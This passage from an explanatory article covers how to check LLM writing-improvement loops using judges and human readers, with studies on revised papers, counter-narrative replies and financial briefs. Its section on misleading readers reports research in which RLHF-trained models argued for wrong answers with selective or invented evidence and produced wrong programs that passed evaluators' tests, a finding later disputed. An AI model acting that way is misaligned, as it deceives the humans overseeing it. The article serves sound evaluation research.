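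If the judge scored the sample higher than the other drafts, the sample probably contained unusually good drafts, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The evaluators choose the adjustment's weight, λ, to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. In the example, using the judge would narrow the margin of error at round 0 from about 7 points to 6, but would barely change it in the last round. The labelled drafts again have to come from the round under test.

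PPI++ gave the most reliable results in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On the biology questions, however, three of its four intervals excluded the true difference, although it found the right direction.

### Researchers who preferred the revised papers

Human readers sometimes confirm that a loop has improved a text. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first had a model search for a rubric whose scores predict how often machine-learning papers get cited. A reviewer model then scored papers with that rubric, a second model rewrote them, and the system continued from the version with the best score. The rewrites could change the text but not the tables of results.

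Readers who had or were working towards a PhD compared 364 original papers with their revised versions, without knowing which was which. Three readers judged each pair.

| Readers who preferred the revised paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 174 |
| 2 of 3 | 113 |
| 1 of 3 | 65 |
| 0 of 3 | 12 |

A majority of readers preferred the revision for 287 papers, or 79%. Of the 1,092 individual votes, 813, or 74%, favoured the revision. The published 95% interval, from 70.1% to 79.0%, is centred on the 74% figure. Both percentages are far above 50%, but 74% is the better estimate of how likely one reader is to prefer the revision.

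The readers also agreed little about individual papers. Two readers of the same paper made the same choice 67% of the time, but they would have agreed 62% of the time if each had simply picked the revision with a probability of 74%, whatever the paper. The result therefore looks more like a general preference for the revised writing than a consensus about which papers had improved. When agreement is this low, a second vote on one pair improves the overall estimate almost as much as a vote on a new pair, which helps evaluators who have more readers than texts.

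Readers can prefer a revision that misstates the science. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have introduced subtle inaccuracies, for example in the description of a method. A paper's own authors could check for these better than a reader who had never seen the experiment.

The human votes also measure the effect of the whole system, not of its rubric alone. Removing the rubric cut the average gain on borderline papers from 3.33 points to 1.24, but the gain is measured with that same rubric. Showing that the rubric helped would require human readers to compare papers revised with and without it.

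### A score that readers confirmed only after a change

Readers were less favourable about a loop that wrote short replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) had 18 model critics imitate pro-Russian users of the social network X. The critics scored each reply from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and how likely people were to share it. Another model used their scores and comments to revise the instructions for writing the next reply.

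Two people then compared 360 pairs of replies from the loop, some with a large difference in critic score and others with a small one. The readers' choices matched the scores only for persuasiveness, and only when the difference was large. They matched little or not at all for the other two qualities. The readers reported unnatural phrasing, grammatical errors, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis.

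The researchers added guidelines on natural and coherent writing to the refined instructions and ran a second check with 480 new pairs of replies. Half of the pairs contained one reply written with the refined instructions and one written with the original instructions. Readers chose the refined reply 82% of the time for persuasiveness, 81% for emotional engagement and 84% for likelihood of sharing. In the other half, both replies came from the same version of the instructions, and readers' choices were consistent with chance.

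Kronfeld and colleagues conclude that the critics' scores correspond to real gains, but the second check doesn't test this. It compared replies by the instructions that produced them, whereas the first check compared them by critic score. Readers may have preferred the refined replies mainly because of the new writing guidelines, which came from human complaints and not from the loop's critics. Comparing the refined instructions with the original ones plus the same guidelines would show what the loop contributed.

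The same two people were also the readers in both checks. Their complaints had shaped the new guidelines, so they were no longer independent of the system they were judging. New readers would have been better, just as a team needs a new final judge once it has used the old one for development.

The readers' choices also don't show whether the replies were true. The researchers did not check individual facts, and a false statement could make a reply more persuasive.

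### Financial briefs that sometimes got worse

Ling and colleagues' study shows what a human check can find that an average hides. It tested revisions based on critiques by human experts, so it doesn't show how well a model criticises. Finance professionals compared three answers to each question about a company, chose the best and explained what they liked and would improve. A language model revised the answers twice, once using the written critiques and once using only the votes.

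Another 100 professionals then rated the winning answer and its two revisions for 50 questions, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the original answers averaged 6.87, those revised with critiques 7.33 and those revised from votes alone 7.29. Both kinds of revision scored higher than the originals by a statistically significant margin, but the 0.04-point advantage of using written critiques over votes alone could easily be chance.

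The original answer still had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions. Weak originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated between 9 and 10 lost an average of 2.2. Ling and colleagues explain that revision restructured good answers unnecessarily and made them less specific, and they suggest revising only answers below a certain quality.

Part of that pattern is probably chance. Each question had only about ten ratings per version, so some originals scored above 9 partly through luck, and their revisions would tend to score lower even if they were just as good. If all the variation between questions were noise, the original rating and the gain would still correlate at about −0.7, compared with the reported −0.90. Evaluators can avoid this problem by sorting the originals with one set of ratings and measuring the change with another.

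The significance test also treats all 500 evaluations as independent, although they came from 100 people and 50 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 50 questions were the ones the first experts had agreed on most, and revision may work differently where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### When readers are misled too

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but a loop may also learn to write text that people wrongly approve. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on a reward meant to predict human approval.

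In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers had the passage but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two versions of the reward. Training raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The model's accuracy barely changed. Some of its arguments used selective or invented evidence.

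Later work disputes the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. In a forum post about the work, they caution that their evidence is not comprehensive. It is therefore uncertain whether ordinary training with human feedback makes models more misleading.

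The dispute matters less for designing a spot check, because readers were already accepting more than 40% of wrong answers before the training. Their overall error rate was then 41% to 43%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need at least 15 minutes to read, so a reader with three minutes has to rely largely on the model's argument. The correct answers came from other people who had no time limit.

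Ling and colleagues' readers also had little time. They spent a median of 21 minutes on five questions, or about four minutes per question to read three versions of a brief, rate them and write comments. The original answers in the pilot averaged between 315 and 696 words, depending on the model, so many readers probably skimmed. Their ratings are good evidence of how a busy professional reacts to a brief but weak evidence of whether its figures are right. Ling and colleagues advise against relying on the method for factual checks.

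Expertise and tools help only if readers use them. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model produced more wrong programs that passed such tests, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

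If readers accept a larger share of wrong drafts in the last round than at round 0, their labels become inflated as a critic's verdicts do. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise without removing the inflation.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by collecting readers' reactions and checking facts as separate tasks. Library members can report which notice they find clearer and friendlier, because their reaction is part of what the notice is for. A staff member with the original request and no time limit can check the dates, the reason for the closure and the phone number. For a college essay, only the applicant can say whether the friend called Lisa exists.

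It also helps to test the readers by planting known errors in some drafts, such as changing 14 March to 24 March, and counting how many they catch. Evaluators should plant errors in both first and last drafts, because polished writing may hide an error that would stand out in a clumsy draft. If readers catch most of the planted errors in first drafts but few in last drafts, their labels can't show that the loop reduced the number of errors, and the evaluators need to give them more time or better sources before repeating the check.
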